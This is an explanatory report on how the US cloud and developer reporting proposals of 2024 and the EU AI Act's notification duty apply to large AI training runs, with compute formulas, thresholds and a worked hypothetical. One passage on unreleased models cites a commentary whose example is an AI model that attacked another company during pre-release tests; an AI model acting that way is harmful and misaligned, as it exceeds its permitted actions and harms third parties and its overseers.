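# Reporting and Monitoring AI Training Runs under Cybersecurity Rules, and Whether Threatening Models Can Be Detected

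## Training runs, rented computing power and the law on cyber threats

Rules on reporting AI training require companies to tell a government when someone is training a large AI model. In the United States, part of this idea grew out of the law against foreign hacking, including a 2015 declaration about hackers that later came to cover AI training. In 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, report foreign customers who use it to train models that could help with cyber attacks. A separate proposal would have made AI developers report on their own training. Both proposals rest on the assumption that someone can recognise such training early and judge from it whether the finished model might be dangerous.

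### What happens in a training run

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement called its architecture. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process in which the model receives a large amount of data and its parameters adapt. To train a language model, the computer takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), measures the error, and adjusts each parameter in the direction that would make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A training run is this whole computation, from its start to the finished weights.

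Developers first pre-train a model on broad data, much of it from the internet. Later training, called post-training or fine-tuning, shapes the pre-trained model with narrower material: examples of good answers, human ratings of the model's output, or problems whose solutions a computer can check and reward (reinforcement learning). The stages can differ greatly in size. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training an Italian model took roughly 250,000 chip-hours, of which pre-training used about 235,000, post-training about 4,000, and two intermediate stages the rest. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much computation as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that later training can, with this little computation, improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase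 in training computation would.

Heim and Koessler's percentages are from 2024, and some developers now put far more computation into reinforcement learning than they did then. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, found that the phases of training are getting harder to tell apart because developers train on text that other models wrote, let models learn from their own attempts, and update released models often.

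The later stage can happen at a different company from the pre-training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the information company Thomson Reuters took a model that another developer had pre-trained and released with open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, and trained it further for legal and tax work. The team never had more than 368 chips, and they put the chip cost of the final three-week run at under $450,000. On their own benchmarks, the resulting model competes with recent models from the largest developers, though it is clearly weaker than several of them at coding.

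Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that companies run many experiments at various scales before they start a model's final training run, and that most of the computation used in research and development goes to work other than that run. An AI company can therefore train on its chips for months before it starts the run that a regulator would care about.

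### Why developers need thousands of chips, and why they rent them

A single Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The figure of 10^26 operations recurs in the American rules, and one A100 at top speed would need about 10,000 years to perform that many.

Developers divide the work of training among many chips, each of which handles part of the data or part of the model. The chips must combine their results before each update to the parameters. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so large runs take place in a cluster, a set of machines that works as one system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in one large data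 centre with a heavy power supply, and that developers usually keep a cluster in one place to limit the overhead of communication between chips.

Building a training cluster is expensive, and a developer may need all of it only during a run, so many developers rent. The *EngGPT2* developers estimated that their whole project cost about €500,000, assuming a price of €2 per chip-hour.

American law calls this kind of renting "Infrastructure as a Service", or IaaS. A 2021 presidential order defines it as any product that gives a customer processing, storage or networks on which the customer can run software it chooses. The definition covers both part of a shared machine and a whole server reserved for one client. The customer controls the operating system and applications, while the provider typically manages most of the hardware. As a result, the provider may know exactly how many chips a customer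 has but very little about what they are computing.

### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the number performed per second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common ways to estimate it, because the EU's AI Act also imposes duties based on amounts of compute.

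One way starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H is the peak number of operations each can perform per second, U is the share of that peak they actually achieve, and L is the running time in seconds. U is always below one, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a newer chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumed that the chips achieved half of this. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

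370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 operations

The Commission gives the figure as 6.5. The calculation depends only on the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, so 100 chips running for 3,700 hours give the same result as 1,000 chips running for 370 hours.

The other way starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training, counting repeats. The six has a simple origin. To make a guess, the computer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. To work out the correction, it performs about four more. The Commission applies this to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

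6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P has to be the number used per token.

One formula suits developers, who choose P and D in advance and can calculate the total before training starts. The other suits cloud providers, who know N and L from their billing and need no information about the model, although they have to measure or guess U. The Commission accepts either method, or another, as long as the model's provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

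Informed estimates of the chips needed for a training run can differ. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud providers as a point of regulation, estimates that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. With the Commission's peak speed for the H100, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. By either estimate, the run takes tens of thousands of chips for three months, so it would have to be deliberate.

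What belongs in the compute total is disputed. When the Commission assesses the most capable models, it counts nearly all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities, including compute used to generate private training text with another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments and safety tests don't count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because they argue that fine-tuning uses little compute by comparison, that many different parties repeat it on the same model, and that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training. Their case was stronger when later training used a negligible share of the compute.

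### From hacking to AI training

On 1 April 2015 President Obama issued Executive Order 13694, which declared a national emergency over cyber attacks from abroad. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate or block transactions involving foreigners. Such an emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year. In March 2026 President Trump extended this one for another year with a notice in the Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), so the legal basis from 2015 remains in force.

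Trump brought cloud providers into the US response to cyber threats with *Executive Order 13984* (2021), issued on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. According to the order, foreign attackers rent American servers, carry out an operation, then move to other servers and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain it through legal process. Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from a US cloud provider and sell it on, make the attackers even harder to find. Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records of their names, payment details and internet addresses, much as banks do with their customers. He also wanted a power to forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or countries where abuse was common.

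The order does not mention AI. It addresses the use of servers to launch attacks, for which a cheap rented machine is enough. The Secretary had 180 days to propose rules, but that September the department published only a request for comments on how to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2021). It did not propose rules until 2024, and by then the subject had broadened.

It had grown because of *Executive Order 14110*, President Biden's long order on AI of 30 October 2023. Biden used two legal powers for two sets of companies, and for cloud providers he relied on the 2015 emergency and IEEPA. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person dealt with them to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used" in cyber attacks. Providers would also have to obtain such reports from their foreign resellers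 and pass them on. In a letter to the leaders of both houses of Congress, Biden presented these duties as a further step against the same cyber threat. In the order, "training run" means only this reportable kind of training, and "foreign person" excludes anyone located in the United States.

IEEPA covers foreign dealings, so it is a poor fit for an American company training a model on its own chips. For developers, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. His order required companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to develop them, to report their current and planned training, who holds the weights, how they protect the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.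 Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security. One example is automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. A model meets the definition even if safeguards stop ordinary users from reaching these abilities.

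Until the Secretary wrote more exact definitions, numerical thresholds applied in place of these descriptions. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For cloud providers, the interim test covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with fast links and a peak of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that peak takes about 100,000 H100 chips, at 989 trillion operations per second each, and at full speed they would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The 60,000-chip cluster in *Governing Through the Cloud* falls short of that peak, even though its 90-day run exceeds 10^26 operations. It would pass the peak threshold if operations were counted in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast, and Biden's text did not specify which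 arithmetic to use.

The department published two proposals in 2024, one under each legal power. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but left the 2015 emergency and his own 2021 order in place.

All of these duties are hard to apply because they depend on a model's "potential" or on what it "could" do, yet they fall due when a customer rents the chips or a developer makes plans, before there is a finished model to test. The parameters are still random or only partly trained, and even the developer has only a design, a dataset and an expectation of what the model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler conclude that a first filter has to use something people can measure easily and early, which for now rules out tests of ability, and that training compute is the best candidate left. But the number of operations doesn't indicate whether a model can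 hack, since a model for writing legal memos and one for finding software vulnerabilities can take exactly the same amount of compute to train.

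## What two United States proposals of 2024 would have required

On 29 January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed rules for cloud providers, and on 11 September it proposed separate rules for AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. It had not finalised either set when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI. The two texts are still worth reading closely because the officials who wrote them had to turn phrases like "potential capabilities" into duties with triggers, forms and deadlines.

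The cloud proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls. It would have required cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers, as Trump's 2021 order had required, and to report certain training runs, as Biden's 2023 order had required. BIS took a key definition in the proposal from its export controls.

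### Identity checks for foreign customers

The identity checks would have applied to any American company that rents out computing power, including resellers, whether or not the computing was for AI. They would also have covered free trials and services such as content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. BIS left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. It estimated that the rules would affect at least 25 companies, or as many as 1,837 if every telecommunications reseller in the country also sold cloud capacity. Its estimate of the yearly cost ranged widely, from about $270,000 to $172 million, largely because it didn't know how many resellers there were.

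Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program, a procedure for establishing who its customers are. The minimum information for a foreign customer was:

- name and address, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- means of payment, such as a credit card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches or manages the account, with the date and time of each access.

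For a company, the provider would also have needed the country under whose laws the company exists and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be a heavy burden and that providers could establish identity without them.

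Before opening the account, the provider would have to verify this information through documents, other methods of its choice, or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. For customers it could not verify, its written program would have to specify when to refuse the account, when to allow limited use under closer monitoring, and when to close the account. BIS expected the checks and record-keeping to take an employee 20 minutes on average.

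The rules would not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. That term includes anyone located in the United States and any company organised under American law. Someone in São Paulo who sets up a company in Delaware and rents servers through it would still face the checks, because the company has a foreign beneficial owner.

Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Every year they would have had to certify to BIS that they had reviewed their program and adapted it to new threats. A new provider would have had to file its first certification before serving any foreign customer. On the form, providers would have reported the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose holders they had failed to verify. They would also have described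 the tools they used to detect the training of a large model whose abilities might help with cyber attacks (a "cyber-relevant model"). BIS gave no example of such a tool.

A provider could have been exempted from the identity checks if it ran an anti-abuse programme that satisfied the Secretary of Commerce. The programme had to include warning signs for suspicious accounts, and voluntary cooperation with criminal investigations counted in the provider's favour. There was no such exemption from the training reports.

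The BIS proposal would have regulated foreign resellers through their American suppliers. Under the proposal, a provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program to the same standard, and the provider had to give BIS a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If evidence emerged that a reseller had no working program, or made no honest effort to prevent attacks, the provider had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

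The Secretary could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner, or for customers in a particular country, after finding a pattern of cyber attacks through American servers. Training a worrying model would not have been enough to justify such an order. An order would have lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

### When a cloud provider would have reported a training run

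The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes even a student's small project. But a provider would have had to report a run only if it was for a foreign person and the model was cyber-relevant.

BIS described a cyber-relevant model as one with capabilities that could aid or automate some part of a cyber attack, and that either meets the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or has other "technical parameters of concern". Its examples of such capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, remotely controlling hacked machines, spreading disinformation, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). This list is so broad that it would exclude few large models, since any fluent language model can write a convincing fake email from a company's IT department.

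The technical conditions would therefore have largely determined which models counted. BIS planned to publish them later as interpretive rules, and any model that met them would count automatically. It suggested that they might include a threshold for pre-training compute but gave no figure. A provider could not have worked out from the proposal which runs to report, and would have had to fall back on the interim figures in Biden's order. BIS also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training such a model.

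The duty applied to any transaction that involved a foreign person, directly or through someone acting for them, and that "results or could result" in someone training a cyber-relevant model. A transaction could be any transfer of value, even one that the parties had only proposed. BIS gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the specifications of the model meet the technical conditions.
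- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a cyber-relevant model.
- An American company trains a model for a foreign client and discovers during the run that the model will meet the conditions after all. The duty to report begins at that point.
- An American company trains such a model for a foreign client on its own equipment in someone else's building. The company has to report, and the owner of the building does not.

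In its third example, BIS acknowledged that people can't always tell at the start what a training run will produce. It wrote that "new insights about the model's capabilities" could trigger a report, but a provider that only rents out the machines may never gain them.

Providers would have had to report only transactions they had "knowledge" of. BIS took the definition from its export controls, where knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. A company that deliberately avoids finding out also counts as knowing. But the section on training reports doesn't require providers to inspect what customers are running, and a provider can fail to look without doing so deliberately. When BIS explained the penalties, it used broader wording, under which a provider breaks the rule if it "knows or should know" of a transaction and doesn't report it.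 That could cover providers that were only careless.

The terms "knowledge" and "could result" leave it unclear how many reports BIS would have received. A foreign customer that rents enough chips could always use them for training, and the provider knows this when it signs the contract. Read literally, the rule would have required a report on every such rental, even if the customer planned to use the chips to run a finished model for its users. BIS's examples suggest a narrower reading, because in each one the American company has agreed to the training, has seen the specifications, or has some reason to believe the customer intends to train.

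The report was due within 15 calendar days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. It would have identified the customer with much the same details as the identity check. It would also have given:

- the estimated number of operations in the run;
- the expected start and end dates;
- the training practices, including the type of AI chip;
- the policies for storing the trained weights and controlling access to them;
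- any security incident in the previous four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to model weights or source code.

A provider could have filled in the operations, dates and chips from its own contract, using the hardware formula for training compute, but would usually have had to ask the customer for the rest. BIS still estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. The list does not include the model's purpose, its training data or any test results, although BIS could have asked for more information, which the provider would have had 15 days to supply. From the first report, officials would have learned that a large run was coming and who was behind it, but almost nothing about whether the model would be good at hacking.

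### One foreign customer, from sign-up to report

Jacaranda, a hypothetical Brazilian company that builds language models, is owned 60% by its founder, 30% by an investor in Lisbon, and 10% by its employees. It opens an account with an American cloud provider to rent 200 chips for experiments. The provider collects Jacaranda's details and verifies its identity, and does the same for the founder and the investor because each owns more than 25%. The experiments are far too small to report.

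A year later Jacaranda negotiates for 20,000 H100 chips for 150 days, to train a new model. Suppose that BIS has set the technical condition at 10^26 operations. The provider assumes that the chips will achieve 40% of their peak speed, and calculates:

20,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (150 × 86,400) ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 operations

The run is just over the threshold. If the provider had assumed 35% of peak speed, it would have calculated 0.9 × 10^26 and might have concluded that it had nothing to report. But a transaction is reportable if it "could" result in such training, so a careful provider would report it in either case.

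If they sign on 1 March, the provider's report is due on 16 March, even if training doesn't start until June. The provider asks Jacaranda how it will protect the weights and whether anyone has broken into its systems. BIS may then send questions. Training can go ahead in the meantime, because the proposal requires neither permission nor a waiting period. BIS could recommend precautions to the provider after assessing its compliance, or open a review of the transaction under its existing rules on technology supply chains.

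If Jacaranda instead rented the same chips through a Brazilian reseller, the reseller would have to report to the American provider by 16 March, and the provider would have to pass the report on to BIS by 31 March. If a provider discovered that its reseller was ignoring the rule and could not get it to comply, the provider would have to stop supplying the reseller.

A provider that knew about the run and filed nothing would risk a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Jacaranda's contract covers 72 million chip-hours. At €2 per chip-hour, the price that the EngGPT2 developers assumed, it is worth €144 million, so the maximum penalty would be about €288 million. Wilful violations are crimes and carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

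### Quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners

BIS published the developer proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It would have required US persons, including universities and the foreign branches of American companies, to notify BIS if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. They would also have had to notify BIS if they planned to do either within six months.

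The compute trigger would have applied to "any AI model", whatever its purpose, so a developer would not have had to judge in advance whether its model could help an attacker. The cloud proposal might have required cloud providers to make that judgment. BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which Biden's threshold was 10^23 operations.

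BIS defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, but did not specify whether developers should add the stages together. Suppose a company uses 0.7 × 10^26 operations to pre-train a model and another 0.5 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The company would have to report this training only if the two stages count as one run.

Companies would have had to email notices to BIS on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, each listing everything they planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers. If BIS wanted clarification, the company would have seven days to provide it, though it could ask for an extension.

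A company with nothing new to report at the next date would have had to confirm this to BIS. After seven consecutive quarterly confirmations, it could have stopped until it had something to report again. A single training run would therefore have kept a company reporting to BIS for almost two years.

Biden's order required BIS to ask about training activities, possession and protection of the weights, and red-team results. BIS said it wanted results on whether a model could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. It also wanted results on biological weapons, on the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. Companies would have had to report the tests they had done, but the proposal did not require them to do any. A developer still planning a run could have answered questions about compute and security but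 would have had no test results to report.

BIS also had to explain how its proposal related to national defence, the purpose of the Defense Production Act. It argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. In its view, the government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use AI to develop weapons. Hostile hacking was one of several concerns in this proposal, but it was the legal basis of the cloud proposal.

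The act bars officials from publishing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies. The estimate could be as low as zero because, as BIS noted in 2024, the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS also estimated that answering would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

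### A cluster exactly at the threshold

BIS defined a large cluster as a set of machines with links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The machines had to be "transitively connected", so two machines belonged to the same cluster if fast links joined them through a third. Biden's interim definition had required the machines to be in a single data centre. BIS dropped that explicit requirement, though it referred to data centre networking. The theoretical peak excluded gains from sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some calculations involving zeros, which raises its advertised speed.

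The peak is the same as in Biden's definition, so in 16-bit arithmetic it again takes about 100,000 H100s to reach it. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, the run takes:

10^6 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

Like Biden, BIS did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. About half as many chips would reach the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so an owner with 70,000 chips could have argued that its cluster was too small to report, and BIS could have disagreed.

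A run of 29 days also fits between two notification dates. A company that decided on 20 April to begin a run on 1 May could finish it by the end of May, and its first notice of the run would be due on 15 July. This is an extreme case, since companies usually plan such runs well in advance, and the owner should already have reported the cluster. But the same could happen on a cluster below the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s need about 58 days for 10^26 operations, which is still less than a quarter. If the developer planned the run after its last notice, BIS would learn of the training only when the model was finished.

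The cluster trigger would have covered owners who never train a model themselves, including cloud providers. Cloud providers would therefore have reported to BIS under both proposals. They would have disclosed that they had a large cluster under the developer proposal, and identified any foreign customer who rented it for a reportable run under the cloud proposal.

### The survey of January 2024

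BIS began collecting information from developers before it had a final rule. On 26 January 2024, three days before it published the cloud proposal, it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Under the developer proposal, companies that had answered the survey in full would have had to report only changes.

In its Federal Register account of the survey, BIS did not name the companies, say how many there were, or summarise their answers. The secrecy provision in the Defense Production Act applies to industrial surveys of this kind. Outsiders therefore can't judge from BIS's account whether companies could answer the questions easily, or whether officials learned anything new from the answers. The survey does show that BIS could demand this kind of information under the act without first writing a new regulation.

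### What remained after the revocation

When Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, he removed the specific instruction behind the training reports. Other parts of the two proposals rest wholly or partly on older law.

| Part of the proposals | Legal basis in 2024 | Position since 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and records for foreign cloud customers | 2021 order and IEEPA | Basis remains |
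| Power to restrict accounts of particular foreigners or countries | 2021 order and IEEPA | Basis remains |
| Identification programs at foreign resellers | Mainly the 2023 order | Express basis gone, though the 2021 order mentions sub-lessees |
| Reports on foreign customers' training runs | 2023 order and IEEPA | Specific instruction gone |
| Quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners | 2023 order and Defense Production Act | Instruction gone, but the act contains its own power to demand information |

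When Trump extended the cyber emergency in March 2025, he listed the 2021 order in his Federal Register notice among the steps presidents had taken to address it, and noted that he had revoked the 2023 order. He repeated both points in a notice a year later.

It would be hard to revive the training reports under the 2021 order alone. That order concerns customers' identities and accounts that attackers use, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, in explaining its proposed regulations, named the 2023 order as the source of its authority to require the reports. An official could try to argue otherwise, because the proposal's formal list of authorities cites IEEPA and the 2021 order but not the 2023 order. A president could restore the reporting duty with a new order, since the emergency is still in force.

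For developers, BIS relied on a power to gather information that Congress gave the president in the Defense Production Act and that a 2012 executive order delegated to the Commerce Department. Trump's revocation left both the act and the 2012 order in place, so BIS could in principle send out another survey like the one of January 2024, although Congress has to renew this part of the act periodically. But BIS lost the president's instruction to collect the reports regularly, along with its definitions and thresholds.

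There is little public record of what happened to the proposals afterwards. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on frtracker.app, a private website that matches proposed rules with final ones, lists no final version of the cloud proposal but does not show how current it is. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, recorded that BIS had not finalised the developer proposal, but it is based on a copy from November 2024, before Trump returned to office. Neither entry shows whether BIS has formally withdrawn its proposals.

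A proposed rule binds nobody, whether it is pending or withdrawn, so a withdrawal would mainly affect how quickly BIS could act. BIS could finalise parts of a pending proposal, but after a withdrawal it would normally have to publish a new one and invite comments again. The identity checks would be the easiest part to finalise. They would help investigators find out after an attack who had rented the servers, but on their own they would not require providers to report training runs to the government.

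## What developers must report at the end of 2026

A developer that starts a very large training run in December 2026 has to notify the European Commission if it plans to offer the model in the European Union. It apparently does not have to notify anyone in the United States. The two federal proposals of 2024 never took effect, and later state laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to tell officials what they are training.

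### The European notice of a large training run

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named offensive hacking, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control over a model among the risks in its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

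Under the act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. That company has the duty to notify, not the cloud provider that rents it the chips.

The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the main figure in the American texts. H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed need about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. At €2 per chip-hour, that would cost about €14 million, so even a fairly small company could cross the threshold.

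The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to *Article 52*, the Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. A run of this size takes planning and computing power set aside in advance, so the Commission's guidelines expect the developer to estimate the total before starting the large pre-training run, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is over the threshold.

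A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep track of its compute throughout the model's development, including after release. Suppose it expects to use 8 × 10^24 operations. With the 30% error that the Commission tolerates, the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25. The developer doesn't have to notify yet, but it has two weeks to do so from when it learns that the model will cross the threshold, for example, because it has decided to add more reinforcement learning.

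Jacaranda, the hypothetical Brazilian company that rents 20,000 H100s for 150 days, would pass 10^25 operations on the fifteenth day of its run. If it plans to offer the model in Europe, and already knows how much compute it will use when it signs the rental contract on 1 March, it has to notify the Commission by 15 March. That is a day before its American cloud provider would have had to report under the cloud proposal. The duty to notify applies even though Jacaranda is in Brazil, and the company must also appoint a representative in the EU before it puts the model on the market there.

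The notice goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page with practical instructions, tells developers to send it through a secure platform called EU SEND. The notice should give the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. Jacaranda would report 1.0 × 10^26 operations and explain that it used the hardware formula.

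Officials would learn less from this notice than from the report in the cloud proposal, which also covered the dates of the run, the type of chip and the security of the weights. Neither covers the model's purpose or its likely abilities. The AI Office can ask for much more afterwards, including technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process and data. It also encourages developers to cooperate informally during training. But the developer doesn't need permission to begin training and can continue while officials read its notice.

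### What the compute count leaves out

Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the arithmetic, a point the American texts left open. A developer therefore can't lower its total by arguing that 8-bit operations count for less than 16-bit ones. If it merges the weights of several models, it has to add up the compute used to produce all of them.

The rules are more lenient about distillation, in which a developer trains one model, often a small one, to imitate another. The developer has to count the compute it used to train the new model and any it used to generate private training text with the original, but not the compute used to train the original. A small model can therefore learn a good deal from a very capable one and stay well below 10^25 operations.

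Companies that modify someone else's model can do even more without reporting it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is another 10^25. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so a company could train an open-weight model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities without having to notify the Commission, even if the Commission knew about the original model.

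For now, compute is also the only thing that can trigger a notice. The act refers to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can adopt other benchmarks for them. Until it does, the only tests in the guidelines are the 10^25 threshold and a similar compute test for modified models. If someone notices that a model below the threshold is dangerous, the Commission can classify it as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

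### How a developer can contest the classification

A developer that crosses the threshold can argue in its notice that the model still doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but the burden of proof is on the developer. It can submit test results or, if it hasn't trained the model yet, forecasts of those results based, for example, on smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, training data, training techniques and expected use of tools. A developer that contests the classification may therefore tell the Commission far more about its plans than one that accepts it.

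The best argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. "High-impact" means comparable to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations at the end of 2026 could show that it performs far worse than the best models and that its training compute barely exceeds the threshold. The Commission says it will take both into account.

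A developer can't escape the classification by promising safeguards, such as making its model refuse requests for help with hacking. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risk and that safeguards are a way of managing it. The American definition of a dual-use foundation model also includes models with such safeguards.

The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it first sends the developer a draft decision and lets the developer respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the developer hears of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission classified a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a review after six months if it has new reasons.

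Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission appears to have published neither the list nor a count of the notices it has received. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many developers have notified the Commission, or how many did so before training rather than after.

### Models that a developer never releases

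The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, argues that this exclusion leaves a serious gap. A company could train a very capable model and test it internally for months, and people could still dispute whether any of the duties applied. The commentary's main example is an OpenAI model that attacked another company during pre-release tests.

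The Commission's reading of the act narrows the gap. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run and expects notice from anyone who trains a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The *General FAQ* adds that internal use can count as putting a model on the market if a company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

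The duty still depends on what the developer intends to do with the model. A company that trains a model only for its own research could argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission. If it later decided to sell the model, the Commission might not learn about it until long after training had finished. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

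A criminal group or an intelligence service that trains a model for its own hacking has no reason to offer it to customers, so the notification duty would not apply. The cloud proposal would have covered such a run if a foreign group or service had rented the chips from an American company that knew about the run.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring it until 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the Commission's new powers. The Commission can now demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer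 with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

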